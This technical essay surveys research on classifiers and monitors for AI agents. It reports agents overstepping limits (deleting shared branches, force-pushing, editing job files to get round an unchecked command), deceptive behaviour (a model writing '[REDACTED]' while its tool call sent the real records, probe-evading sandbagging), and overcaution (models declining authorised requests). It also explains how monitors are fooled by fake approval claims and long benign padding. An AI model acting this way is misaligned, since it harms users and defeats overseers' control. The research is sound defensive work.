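A classifier can't rely on the model's prose to explain its tool calls, because the two can contradict each other. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools for regulated work, including the clinical database in the example above, and tried to get them to misuse the tools. They scored 17,420 runs, including some legitimate requests for comparison, and recorded separately whether the model refused in its final message and whether it had attempted a forbidden call.

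All six models sometimes refused in text but still attempted the forbidden call. This happened in 219 runs even when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) told the model to check that each action was authorised. When the system prompt encouraged tool use instead, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in 211 of its 266 refusals (79%), compared with 7% of refusals for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

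Some of these cases may be less serious than they sound, because Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the last message. A model that looked up the records and then declined to reveal them would count as a contradiction. Others are hard to excuse, such as runs in which GPT-5.2 wrote "[REDACTED]" in place of sensitive values in its visible text while its tool call contained the real ones.

The experiment tests models, not classifiers, but it shows a problem with training labels. In the tool-encouraging condition, 84% of GPT-5.2's runs on harmful requests included a forbidden call, and 28% included both a forbidden call and a refusal. Annotators who read only the text and marked refusals as safe would mislabel a third of the runs with forbidden calls. Labels for the user's intent would still be correct, since the request was an attempt at misuse whatever the model did next, but labels for the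 model's output have to cover the calls.

In CUAHarm, Tian and colleagues gave models the same common malicious prompts as chatbots and as agents with a terminal, with different system prompts. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 4% of them as a chatbot and 21% as an agent, and most of the other models also completed more as agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed fewer, dropping from 29% to 17%. This comparison also measures the models' own refusals, but because it keeps the harm constant, it is cleaner evidence that the setting matters than a comparison between drug recipes and firewall commands.

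### Text from files and programs

Agents read far more than their users type. A security analyst may have an agent read a malware report in order to write a detection rule, and a classifier that treats the whole transcript as the user's words will flag the analyst for describing an attack they are trying to stop. Another user may type only "carry out the plan in notes.txt", where the file describes how to break into a company, and a classifier that ignores files will miss the attack. In a long session, the lines that reveal the user's purpose may also be a tiny share of the text.

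The classifier therefore needs information about where each passage came from. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) tested whether language models use this information, using 123 pairs of records with the same tool call and the same surrounding text. In one record of each pair, the instruction behind the call came from the user, and in the other it came from untrusted tool output. Only the user had authority to give orders, so a good judge should give the second record the higher risk score.

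A 0.5-billion-parameter model gave both records the same score every time, which counts as 50%. A 3-billion-parameter model reached only 56%, mostly because it scored 108 of the pairs as ties, while a 7-billion-parameter model reached 97%. So at least one fairly small model can use authorship when the record states it plainly. Ray's rule suits planted instructions, where the user is the victim. In misuse cases, the user's own instruction may be the harmful part, and a model that treats whatever the user says as trustworthy would get those cases wrong.

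*ToolSafe* (2026) describes a guard model that makes three separate predictions before each tool call. It predicts first whether the user's request is harmful, then whether a third party's attack prompted the proposed call, and finally whether the call itself is safe. Only the first is a misuse label in the sense used here. In the malware-report example, such a guard could recognise alarming file contents and still judge the analyst's request harmless.

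### Llama Guard 3 on two kinds of violation

Ray also ran Llama Guard 3 8B on two sets of examples. It flagged 85% of the violations in a curated set of 60 actions and wrongly blocked 9% of the permitted ones. The other set came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in material that an agent reads. Llama Guard flagged 54% of the attackers' instructions in that set and 10% of the users' tasks.

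Llama Guard 3 did better on the curated examples, which were tool calls written out as text, than on the AgentDojo examples, which were plain sentences of instruction without any tool calls or results around them. The curated examples looked less like chat, so the shift from chat to agent formats doesn't explain the weaker result on AgentDojo.

The kind of harm changed along with the format, so the comparison can't show that format alone caused the drop, or even that it contributed. Ray's curated set covered violations of rules on matters such as payments and personal data, as well as planted instructions and destructive actions. An AgentDojo instruction can sound like an ordinary errand, and it counts as a violation because an attacker wrote it. Ray's explanation is that categories designed for harmful content transfer only partly to violations of an agent's policy.

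General-purpose models also did worse on AgentDojo, which supports this reading. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, had AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.998 on the curated set and about 0.81 on AgentDojo. Neither is a specialised chat moderator, so the AgentDojo examples are probably harder to label from their text. The AgentDojo set is also small. Llama Guard 3 caught 19 of its 35 attacker instructions, and the 95% confidence interval for the model's recall runs from about 38% to 70%.

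In the next test, Ray kept the harm in the 35 instructions the same but added a short claim to each one that an administrator had already approved the action. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the share that Gemma 2 9B missed rose from 23% to 80%. The share missed clearly increased for eight of the eleven models, by 20 to 60 percentage points. Two Claude models missed slightly fewer, though the change was within the margin of error. A claim of approval can be relevant when it comes from someone with the authority to approve the action, but anyone could have added this text.

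### What activation probes respond to

Activation probes read the model's internal state instead of judging the words directly, but two studies at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, give reasons to doubt that this makes them harder to fool.

Fomin, David and LeVi, in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, tested whether probes can detect a harmful action before the model produces it. In one test, they wrote an unsafe opening for Llama 3.1 8B's answer and recorded the model's activations at the end of that opening. A probe could identify the prompt's subject from these activations almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for predicting what the model would do next reached an AUROC of 0.801 and was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. When the researchers trained probes on one subject and tested them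 on another, five of the six combinations gave no improvement.

Another probe perfectly separated a fine-tuned coding model from its original version (AUROC 1.000), but its score did not cross the threshold in any of 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe course of action. The difference it had learned between the two models was real but did not predict what the model would do next.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports a more direct test of whether probes depend on the words around a behaviour. The researchers built probes for three behaviours: sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), sycophancy and bias. They then removed the passages that gave the behaviour away, such as instructions in the system prompt or the model's written reasoning, and AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. They also trained models to behave in these ways without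 mentioning it. On those models, the sandbagging probe's AUROC fell from 0.89 in the original test to 0.51, no better than guessing, and the bias probe's fell from 0.74 to 0.58.

A harmful tool call with no harmful prose around it resembles a sandbagging model that never mentions sandbagging, so a probe trained on chat could plausibly miss it. But neither study covers misuse by users. A misuse probe also has an advantage over the probes that Fomin and colleagues tested, because it can read the call after the model has written it. The argument `patient_records` is textual evidence that the probe can use if it has learned to.

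Developers could check this by comparing pairs of transcripts that differ by a single edit. Changing `patient_records` to `adverse_events_summary` should lower the score. In the login-bug example, renaming `test_blocks_password_guessing` to `test_7` should make almost no difference. If a probe's score changes with the test name but not with the argument, the probe is responding to the words around the action.

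## Long transcripts and the pooling of scores

An activation probe scores every token, and a pooling rule combines those scores into the single number used to decide whether to raise an alarm. A pooling rule can work well on a chat request of thirty tokens and fail on an agent session of thirty thousand, even if the token scores are equally accurate in both.

### Pooling rules

Write s_j for the score of token j and n for the number of tokens.

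| Rule | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1/n) Σ s_j | Every token counts equally |
| Maximum | max s_j | The highest-scoring token decides |
| Attention-weighted | Σ a_j s_j, where a_j = exp(q·y_j) / Σ exp(q·y_i) | Tokens count more if the probe has learned to give them weight |
| Rolling window | max over t of (1/w)(s_{t−w+1} + … + s_t) | The highest average over any w neighbouring tokens decides |

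Here y_j is the activations at token j (often after a small neural network has transformed them), q is a learned set of weights and w is the window length. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) introduced the rolling window for probes. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues proposed a similar method that computes a running average, gradually reducing the weight of older tokens, and again takes the highest value.

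The same rules apply when a classifier scores tool calls instead of tokens. A system that stops a session at the first alarm in effect uses the maximum score over the session's calls.

### One harmful passage in a growing text

Suppose a harmful passage is 20 tokens long, each of its tokens scores +3, and the alarm threshold is 0. The scores of benign tokens are independent and follow a bell curve with mean −4 and standard deviation 1. For attention pooling, assume the probe gives each harmful token 150 times the weight of a benign one. The middle columns of the table give the expected score of a text that contains the passage. The last column is for entirely benign text.

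| Length in tokens | Mean | Attention-weighted | Benign texts that the maximum flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.67 | 2.98 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | −3.86 | 1.28 | 3% |
| 10,000 | −3.99 | −2.38 | 27% |
| 100,000 | −4.00 | −3.80 | 96% |

The mean score falls below the threshold once the text has more than 15 benign tokens. Attention pooling keeps the score above the threshold in much longer texts, but its weights must add up to one, so enough benign tokens will still outweigh the harmful passage.

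Taking the maximum finds the passage at every length, but the FPR rises with length because each extra benign token is another chance for a stray high score. Raising the threshold to about 1.6 would bring the FPR at 100,000 tokens back to 0.1%. The classifier would then miss harmful short requests whose highest-scoring token is between 0 and 1.6, so no single threshold suits both lengths.

A rolling window of ten tokens does best here. It scores the passage at +3 or more however long the transcript is, and an average of ten independent benign tokens almost never reaches 0. But real tokens are not independent, so a harmless report about password guessing can raise the scores of a whole paragraph, and averaging over neighbouring tokens does little to lower them. The window can also be too wide. If the only harmful text is the argument `patient_records` and it takes up two tokens, the highest-scoring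 window averages (2 × 3 − 8 × 4) / 10 = −2.6 and raises no alarm.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) presents probes designed to give isolated high scores less weight. The probes are meant to detect requests about chemical and biological weapons, where experts' harmless questions use much of the same vocabulary. The method averages scores over windows of 16 tokens, then takes the mean of the eight highest windows. Training also penalises uneven scores across the most suspicious parts of benign conversations, but not harmful ones, because the evidence in those may be in separate places.

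At a false positive rate of 1%, the method improved recall by about 36% relative to strong earlier probes. On chemical weapons questions with Llama 3.1 8B, pooling alone raised a version of AUROC that emphasises low false positive rates only from 78.9% to 81.0%, which is within the variation between training runs. One reason may be that the windows overlap, so a single extreme token can raise the scores of all eight. He and colleagues also report that performance still deteriorates in long professional conversations full of technical terms, a description that also fits much agent work.

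### From calls to sessions

The same arithmetic applies to calls. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.4% of benign tool calls and a session contains 200 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.004)^200 = 1 − 0.996^200 ≈ 55%

Over a session of 200 calls, a false positive rate of 0.4% per call becomes 55% per session. At the SWE-chat average of 110 calls, it would be 36%. To keep the session rate to 1% over 200 calls, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one call in 20,000. The two-stage classifier in Claude Code's auto mode has the same problem across the calls it checks.

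Errors within a session are rarely independent. An application sends the growing record of the session back to the model at each step, so a file that triggers one false alarm can trigger another on the next call. If each block of ten calls shared the same outcome, the session would have only 20 independent chances of a false alarm, and the probability of at least one would fall to 7.7%. False alarms could also be concentrated in certain sessions. If they all occurred in the 5% of sessions that deal with security, and the classifier flagged 8% of calls in those sessions, the overall rate per call would still be 0.4%, but only about 5% of sessions would contain a false alarm, and those would average 16 each.

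According to Gao, if p is the FPR per call and n is the number of calls, the FPR per session lies between p and the smaller of np and 1, whatever the dependence between calls. In this example, the range is 0.4% to 80%. A developer therefore can't work out the rate per session from the rate per call alone, even if the per-call estimate is based on many calls.

Results from Alfano and colleagues show how large the effect of correlation can be. They divided each agent transcript into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. In wholly benign transcripts, their probe flagged 0.80% of chunks and 5.44% of transcripts. Their other figures imply about 13 scored chunks per benign transcript, so if false alarms were independent, the probe would have flagged about 10% of these transcripts. Correlation probably explains much of the difference, but variation in transcript length also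 lowers the rate, because further alarms in a transcript that is already flagged don't count again.

A developer could require several alarms before acting. With 200 independent calls, requiring two would cut the session rate from 55% to 19%, and requiring three would cut it to about 5%. The rule would barely help in the example with alarms concentrated in security sessions, because those sessions have 16 alarms each. It would also miss an attack that consists of one harmful call.

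Alfano and colleagues instead set their thresholds on whole transcripts, because one false alarm can interrupt an entire session. They used separate thresholds for user requests and model output, found the chunk in each benign transcript that scored highest relative to its threshold, and adjusted both thresholds together until at most 5% of the validation transcripts raised an alarm. This method accounts for correlation between chunks automatically, but the resulting thresholds suit only traffic with a similar mix of lengths and subjects.

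### Gemini probes on very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues test pooling on long text most directly. They built probes to detect requests for cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and trained almost all of them on short prompts. The training data they list includes 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short benign prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. For each design, they trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error.

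The long test prompts combined short requests with enough public code repositories to approach Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. The benign prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. In the attacks, the harmful request came at the beginning, at the end or just before the last repository.

They chose each threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates on validation data:

τ* = the τ that minimises Σ w_i e_i / Σ w_i

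Here e_i is the error rate on dataset i, and the weights w_i, given earlier, are 50 for ordinary false alarms, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on security questions. According to the paper's description of the data splits, validation used only short attacks and ordinary short prompts. In practice, the rule therefore weighted false alarms ten times as heavily as missed attacks, and no long prompt influenced the threshold.

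| Classifier | Benign long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 0.5% | 99.1% | 13.7% |
| Attention probe, short training | 0.0% | 87.9% | 10.0% |
| Attention probe, long training | 1.2% | 1.3% | 9.4% |
| Maximum-pooled probe, 20 heads | 82.1% | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Linear probe, running average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 11.4% |
| Selected rolling-window probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 8.6% |
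| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.6% |

The results closely match the toy example. The mean-pooled probe detected most short attacks, so it could detect harmful requests, but it missed almost all of them when they were surrounded by code, because averaging diluted their signal. With attention pooling, the same failure began at longer transcript lengths, but the transcripts tested were still too long for it to help.

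Another comparison changes little except the pooling. Kramár and colleagues trained a probe with attention pooling, then switched to max pooling when they ran it on the test prompts. The switch reduced the share of long attacks missed from 87.9% to zero, but raised the share of benign long prompts flagged from zero to 44%. These figures show attention pooling triggering too rarely on long prompts, although Kramár and colleagues write that it overtriggers on long contexts.

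The maximum-pooled probe that flagged 82% of benign prompts had 20 heads. Each head finds its own highest-scoring token, and the probe then adds the results. A similar probe with the default ten heads flagged only 7.8%. Test errors for maximum pooling varied widely between training runs, so the 82% figure is better evidence that the method is unstable than that its false positive rate is typically so high.

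Training the attention probe on long prompts nearly solved the problem, but it cost about 22 times as much as training on short ones. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the accelerators' memory, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out. The rolling-window probe achieved similar results without long training data. It computes an attention-weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest as its score. An automated search over about 2,500 designs also produced probes that use maximum-like pooling. The best of them missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of benign long prompts, although the search used feedback from some long prompts.

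The sample of long attacks probably numbered 231, because nearly all the published miss rates correspond to whole numbers of misses out of 231. The paper gives larger sizes, 1,718 in one place and 436 in another. If the sample was 231, the selected probe missed seven attacks, and the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate is about 1.5% to 6%. The difference between the mean and the rolling window is far too large to be chance, but chance could explain the differences among the best classifiers.

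The threshold also matters. When Kramár and colleagues had earlier given missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5, the selected design flagged only 0.4% of benign long prompts but missed 10% of long attacks. Better pooling also did not help catch disguised requests. The selected probe missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story.

Like agent transcripts, these long prompts contain a lot of code that the user did not type. But they have no tool calls, program output or notes from the model between steps, and each attack is a single request in one place. A user who directs an agent through an attack may spread the evidence over dozens of calls, none of which would raise the score of a ten-token window very much. The prompts are also much longer than most agent transcripts. The median transcript in Alfano and colleagues' data had about 19,000 tokens.

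Results on that dataset also suggest that pooling matters less when a probe trains on long transcripts. Alfano and colleagues compared three designs trained on agent work. One scored tokens separately, one used attention pooling, and their own updates a small memory as it processes the transcript. At the 5% setting, the three caught 92.7% to 94.1% of harmful transcripts and flagged 5.3% to 6.0% of benign ones.

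The designs differed more in locating the harm. The probe with a memory caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 83.3% for the one that scored tokens separately. The attention probe caught 88.4%, but it flagged 16.7% of benign chunks, while the probe with a memory flagged 10.8%. On ordinary coding sessions, some longer than a million tokens, the attention probe flagged 1.62%, about three times the rate of the probe with a memory.

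### The cascade and its error bars

Kramár and colleagues also combined the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade with two thresholds. The cascade treats a prompt as benign if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if the score is above the upper one. Flash classifies prompts with scores in between.

To find good pairs of thresholds, they started with a cascade that sent every prompt to Flash. They then moved prompts from Flash to the probe, working inward from both ends of the probe's score range. At each step they chose the end where saving a call to Flash added the least error. Moving a prompt can even reduce the error, because the probe is sometimes right when Flash is wrong.

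The best combination sent about 8% of cases to Flash and had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone. An appendix gives the share as about 3% for the same setting, so the cost is uncertain by a factor of more than two. At either share, the combination would cost far less than having Flash read everything.

The accuracy advantage is less certain. The 95% intervals overlap for most of the settings, and Kramár and colleagues warn against reading much into the order of the settings. They also traced the trade-off between cost and error by trying thresholds on the test data, which tends to favour the cascade. The error bars for a probe show how much the result would vary with a new set of 100 random starts, while those for Flash show the uncertainty from a limited number of test prompts. The probe's bars therefore leave out the uncertainty from having so few long attacks.

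A cascade can't correct bad pooling in its first stage. If a mean-pooled probe gives a long attack a very low score, the cascade accepts it as benign without sending it to Flash. It also skips Flash when a harmless prompt scores above the upper threshold, and raises a false alarm.

### Length and language-model classifiers

A prompted language model has no explicit pooling rule, but a long transcript can still make it miss harm. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones. The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better on the long ones, so the problem does not affect every model equally.

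More recent models have the same weakness on a harder task. Martin and Roger, in *Classifier Context Rot*, asked language models to find subtly dangerous actions in coding agents' transcripts. Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed these actions 2 to 30 times as often after 800,000 tokens of benign activity as when the actions appeared alone. Repeating the instructions at intervals through the transcript partly restored detection.

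The agent took the dangerous actions, so the study did not test whether the models could detect misuse by a user. Martin and Roger adjusted the prompts to keep false alarms below 2% on clean transcripts, but did not measure that rate precisely. The results on how each model's performance changed with transcript length are therefore more reliable than the comparison between models.

### Compressing the trajectory

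A classifier could also learn to summarise a transcript before judging it. In *TRACE*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed such a system for agent transcripts. They wanted to catch harm that becomes clear only when a classifier connects several steps that each look safe.

TRACE uses two copies of the same language model. The compressor reads the whole trajectory followed by 16 extra tokens whose values it has learned in training. Its internal states at those 16 positions form a compact numerical summary. The reader then receives the original trajectory with the summary attached at the end, and a final layer converts its last internal state, h, into a probability that the trajectory is unsafe:

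p = σ(w·h)

where w is a learned set of weights and σ is the logistic function. Training needs only one label for each trajectory. It adjusts the 16 tokens, a small set of added weights in the compressor and the final layer. Keeping the original text is important because 16 positions can't hold every detail of a long run.

TRACE had the highest accuracy on three agent-safety benchmarks with each of four underlying models. On R-Judge, which has shorter trajectories, it beat ordinary fine-tuning by only 0.8 to 2.9 percentage points, compared with 1.6 to 14.6 points on the other two.

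Hong and colleagues also varied the length of the text on the LongSafety benchmark. As the text grew to more than 8,000 words, TRACE's safety rate, the benchmark's measure of success, fell from about 79% to 76%. The rate for MAGE, a method that updates a written memory after each step, fell from about 78% to 55%, probably because MAGE has to select what to store before it is clear which early details will matter.

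The evidence that the summary itself causes the improvement is mixed. Removing the summary reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy on R-Judge from 93% to 48%. But the reader's weights stay fixed in training, so removing the summary also removes nearly everything that training could adjust. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same model reached 92% without any summary. Replacing the learned tokens with random ones reduced accuracy on ASSEBench from 92% to 71%. This is better evidence that the compressor learns something useful, because the summary stays the same size.

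Eight thousand words is still short for agent work. It is probably shorter than the median transcript in Alfano and colleagues' data and about a hundredth the length of the Gemini prompts. Like the tests in *AgentDoG*, the benchmarks don't isolate misuse by the user, and the results don't include a false positive rate at a fixed threshold.

TRACE also has practical drawbacks that simple pooling avoids. Two language models must process the whole trajectory. Because the compressor needs the complete record, TRACE can't stop an agent partway through unless it runs again at each step, in which case the session arithmetic would apply again. People can't read the summary, so a reviewer deciding whether an alarm was justified would still need to search the original transcript.

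## Authorisation: when the same command can be harmful or harmless

Better pooling can ensure that one decisive command affects the final score, but a classifier may not be able to judge the command from its text, which can be the same whether the command is harmful or harmless. Scanning a range of network addresses is routine for the network's administrator, but may be the start of a break-in if anyone else does it. Deleting forty branches of a code repository is tidying up if the user asked for it, but it does damage if the user meant only the copies on their own laptop.

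Write c for the missing context, such as who owns the network or what the user allowed. The probability that a text is misuse is an average over the possible contexts:

p(y=1|x) = Σ_c p(y=1|x, c) p(c|x)

Suppose a hundred chat users send the same request to scan an address range. They receive only an explanation, which the policy allows, so reviewers label all hundred requests benign. In an agent product, the same request starts a real scan. If 30 of every hundred users have no authority over the network, a classifier that reads only the request must still give all hundred the same score. Blocking them all stops 70 legitimate users, while allowing them all misses 30 unauthorised scans.

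Reweighting the chat data can't repair this. An importance weight w(x) = p_t(x)/p_s(x) depends only on the text, so it multiplies the benign and harmful copies of a text by the same number, which then cancels:

w(x) p_s(x, y) / Σ_y′ w(x) p_s(x, y′) = p_s(y|x)

Reweighting the hundred chat requests leaves the share labelled misuse at zero, and more chat data would not help. The classifier needs c itself, for example a record of which networks the customer owns. Without c, the developer must treat the whole group the same way. Anthropic does this in its four categories of cyber use when it blocks penetration testing by default.

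### Tests that change only the permission

Two recent benchmarks hold the requested action fixed and vary the authority behind it. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote scenarios in which, for example, an agent may issue a refund while a manager's delegation is active but not after the manager has withdrawn it. Qwen3Guard, a guard model with fixed content-safety categories, allowed all 80 lawful requests in the test set and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. They included it as a control because it was not built to check permissions, but many products place this type of guard in front of an agent.

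The task is not especially hard for a model that receives the policy and the evidence. Qwen3.5-27B, a general model, and gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard that accepts custom policies, judged all 160 requests correctly. On 1,215 requests taken from public examples of access-control software, Qwen3.5-27B judged 99.1% correctly. On the same set, gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly denied 174 of the 767 requests that the policies allowed, in one case because it missed that permission was granted indirectly.

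Jing and colleagues also found that a system can block an action without judging whether it was permitted. When they asked Qwen3.5-9B for a structured review, it gave no usable decision on 117 to 124 of the 160 requests, and the system blocked all of those by default. An evaluator who counted only prevented harm would have credited the model for those blocks.

*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests the models that act rather than separate classifiers. Each of its 135 pairs contains the same request in two cases, one where the model should carry it out and one where it should refuse. In one type of pair, a memo asks the agent to email a client's contact list, and the only difference is whether the system had verified the memo's author as a colleague.

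Without that information the two cases are identical, and ten leading models got both right in only 5.8% of pairs. A model that guesses, acting on identical input with probability q, gets a pair right with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 25%. The models scored well below that limit partly because they carried out both requests in 55% of pairs.

When the input included the author's verified identity and a list of what the user could do, the models got 49% of pairs right. They still failed to complete 37% of the authorised requests, most often citing the sensitivity of the data. Models therefore need this context but may not use it well. Siu and colleagues conclude that the surrounding software should check authority. However, blocking every unauthorised call would have raised the score only to 63%, because a check can't make a model complete a permitted task.

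### How Claude Code's auto mode checks a call

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode has to judge whether the agent's actions are permitted during live coding sessions. It is meant to detect overreach by the agent, not misuse by the user.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent lists the branches on the shared server, selects some by name and tries to delete them. Each call it makes goes through these steps:

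1. Claude Code consults an allowlist. Tools that only read or search files run immediately, as do actions covered by the user's own narrow rules. Broad rules, such as permission to run any Python command, stop applying in auto mode because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately, on the reasoning that version control lets the user review them.
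3. All other calls go to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.
4. The system removes the agent's own prose and all tool results from the transcript, leaving the user's messages and the tool calls.
5. A fast first stage answers yes or no in a single token, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking.
6. If the first stage flags the call, a second stage reads the same input and reasons in writing before it decides.

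Anthropic's later announcement describes every tool call as passing through the classifier, but steps 1 and 2 show that many never reach it.

Both stages use a prompt with more than twenty default rules on what to block, a few exceptions, and instructions for judging what the user authorised. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised unless the user said otherwise. The user asked to clean up old branches but did not mention the shared server, so the classifier should block the deletion.

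Removing the agent's prose prevents it from influencing the classifier with unsupported claims, such as that the branches are the agent's own. Removing tool results keeps out instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page. A separate probe scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything suspicious. When Anthropic restored both kinds of text, the classifier did worse on real cases of overreach. A version that read only tool calls missed the fewest of these cases but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

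If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, a classifier that sees only the reduced input can't tell whether the agent found the job ID in a query or made it up.

The session normally continues after a block. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route, and a person takes over after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. A false alarm therefore usually leads to just one retry, so a 55% chance of at least one false alarm in a 200-call session is much easier to tolerate than it would be if the classifier stopped the agent.

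### Danger and consent

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data outside the company.

| | Real calls wrongly blocked | Real overreach missed | Synthetic data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

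The second stage can only release calls that the first has flagged, so it was bound to reduce false alarms and add misses. The trade-off was favourable because the second stage released about 95% of the wrongly flagged calls but only about 11% of the real overreach that the first had caught.

The miss rate on real overreach is much less certain than the false positive rate. Seventeen per cent of 52 cases is nine misses, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. (The 6.6% does not match any whole number out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.) The sample also includes only cases where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. It leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which could be easier or harder to catch.

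In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it identified a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared repository, but accepted "Clean up the PR" as permission, although the user had only asked to tidy a proposed code change. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried changing the prompt but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

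This fits the formula above. A model can learn from text that force-pushing is dangerous, and that remains true wherever the command appears. But whether the user agreed to a particular push depends on c, and the transcript often contains only part of c.

### Rules missing from the input

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling "the stale jobs" in a range where some jobs belonged to other people. The agent carried out 81% of the unsafe actions it attempted. This was partly because 93 of the 253 actions that changed something were file edits inside the project, which the classifier does not check. When the usual command was unavailable, the agent often edited the file that recorded the jobs or the stored objects instead. Of the calls it did check, the classifier missed 70% of the unsafe ones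 and blocked 32% of the safe ones.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these rates with Anthropic's 17%, which measures accidental overreach in ordinary work. In a later study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution. They ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, and recorded 143 actions that the answer key classed as out of scope. In 132 of them, the agent broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor any tool output. One such rule allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request had not mentioned ownership.

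A cautious classifier could still have blocked those actions because the user had not clearly approved them, but it would have had to block many authorised actions too. In the original runs, none of the three products blocked out-of-scope and authorised actions at significantly different rates.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating the permitted scope, and had the products judge the same recorded actions again.

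| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell because the classifier had gained information about c, whereas moving a threshold normally reduces one kind and increases the other. Changing to a stronger model gave no such improvement. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more, and Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 only because the stronger model refused to give any second-stage verdict and the product treats a refusal as a block.

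The individual percentages are rough. Claude Code's figures are based on only 24 out-of-scope actions, and three rounds of judging the same 24 under the original requests gave 13, 10 and 16 misses. The added sentences also came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which few users' instructions would be. The results are therefore closer to an upper limit on the benefit of clear permissions than to a forecast.

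Information about a command's target helped only when the scope of permission was clear. Yang and colleagues ran a common checking procedure with ten model settings. Adding tool outputs to the original requests changed the miss rate from 58% to 62%. When the scope was stated, adding them reduced the miss rate from 9% to 2%. For example, a command to cancel a job may contain only a number, while the owner's name appears in the output of an earlier query. Knowing the owner is of little use until the user has said whose jobs the agent may cancel. This qualifies Anthropic's case for removing tool results. Removing them protects against planted instructions, but it also withholds information that is more useful to a classifier when the permission rules are clear.

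Even a classifier with the right information may give too little weight to whether the user authorised an action. OpenAI's reviewer for Codex rates both how risky an action is and how clearly the user authorised it. In one run with the scope stated, it rated authorisation as low for 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually on the grounds that the effects were small or reversible.

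OpenAI's own tests gave much better results. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier version of the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved, and blocked 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach. Those cases covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations, which are more visibly dangerous than cancelling a colleague's job, so the two sets of results are compatible.

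Stating what agents are authorised to do also changes what they attempt. When Yang and colleagues reran the complete tasks with the scope stated, none of the agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) removed the statement of what the user had authorised from otherwise identical prompts, and Claude Code's rate of overreach rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. This figure is unrelated to the classifier's 17% miss rate.

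Developers can supply some of this context automatically. According to Anthropic, an organisation can list the code repositories, storage and domains that it trusts, and auto mode's classifier treats any other destination as external. By August 2026, Anthropic had added checks on whether a destructive command would discard unsaved work and whether the destination of a code upload is public or private. Uploading a file to a public repository would be a leak even though uploading it to the team's private one may be routine. The added context and new data-handling rules together cut the miss rate on attacks devised by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, from 12% to 7%. The test doesn't show how much each contributed.

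### The comparison with human approvers

An automatic check may miss many dangerous commands and still catch more than the people it replaces. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which suggests that many click without reading. The company had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%).

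Testers also became less careful. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

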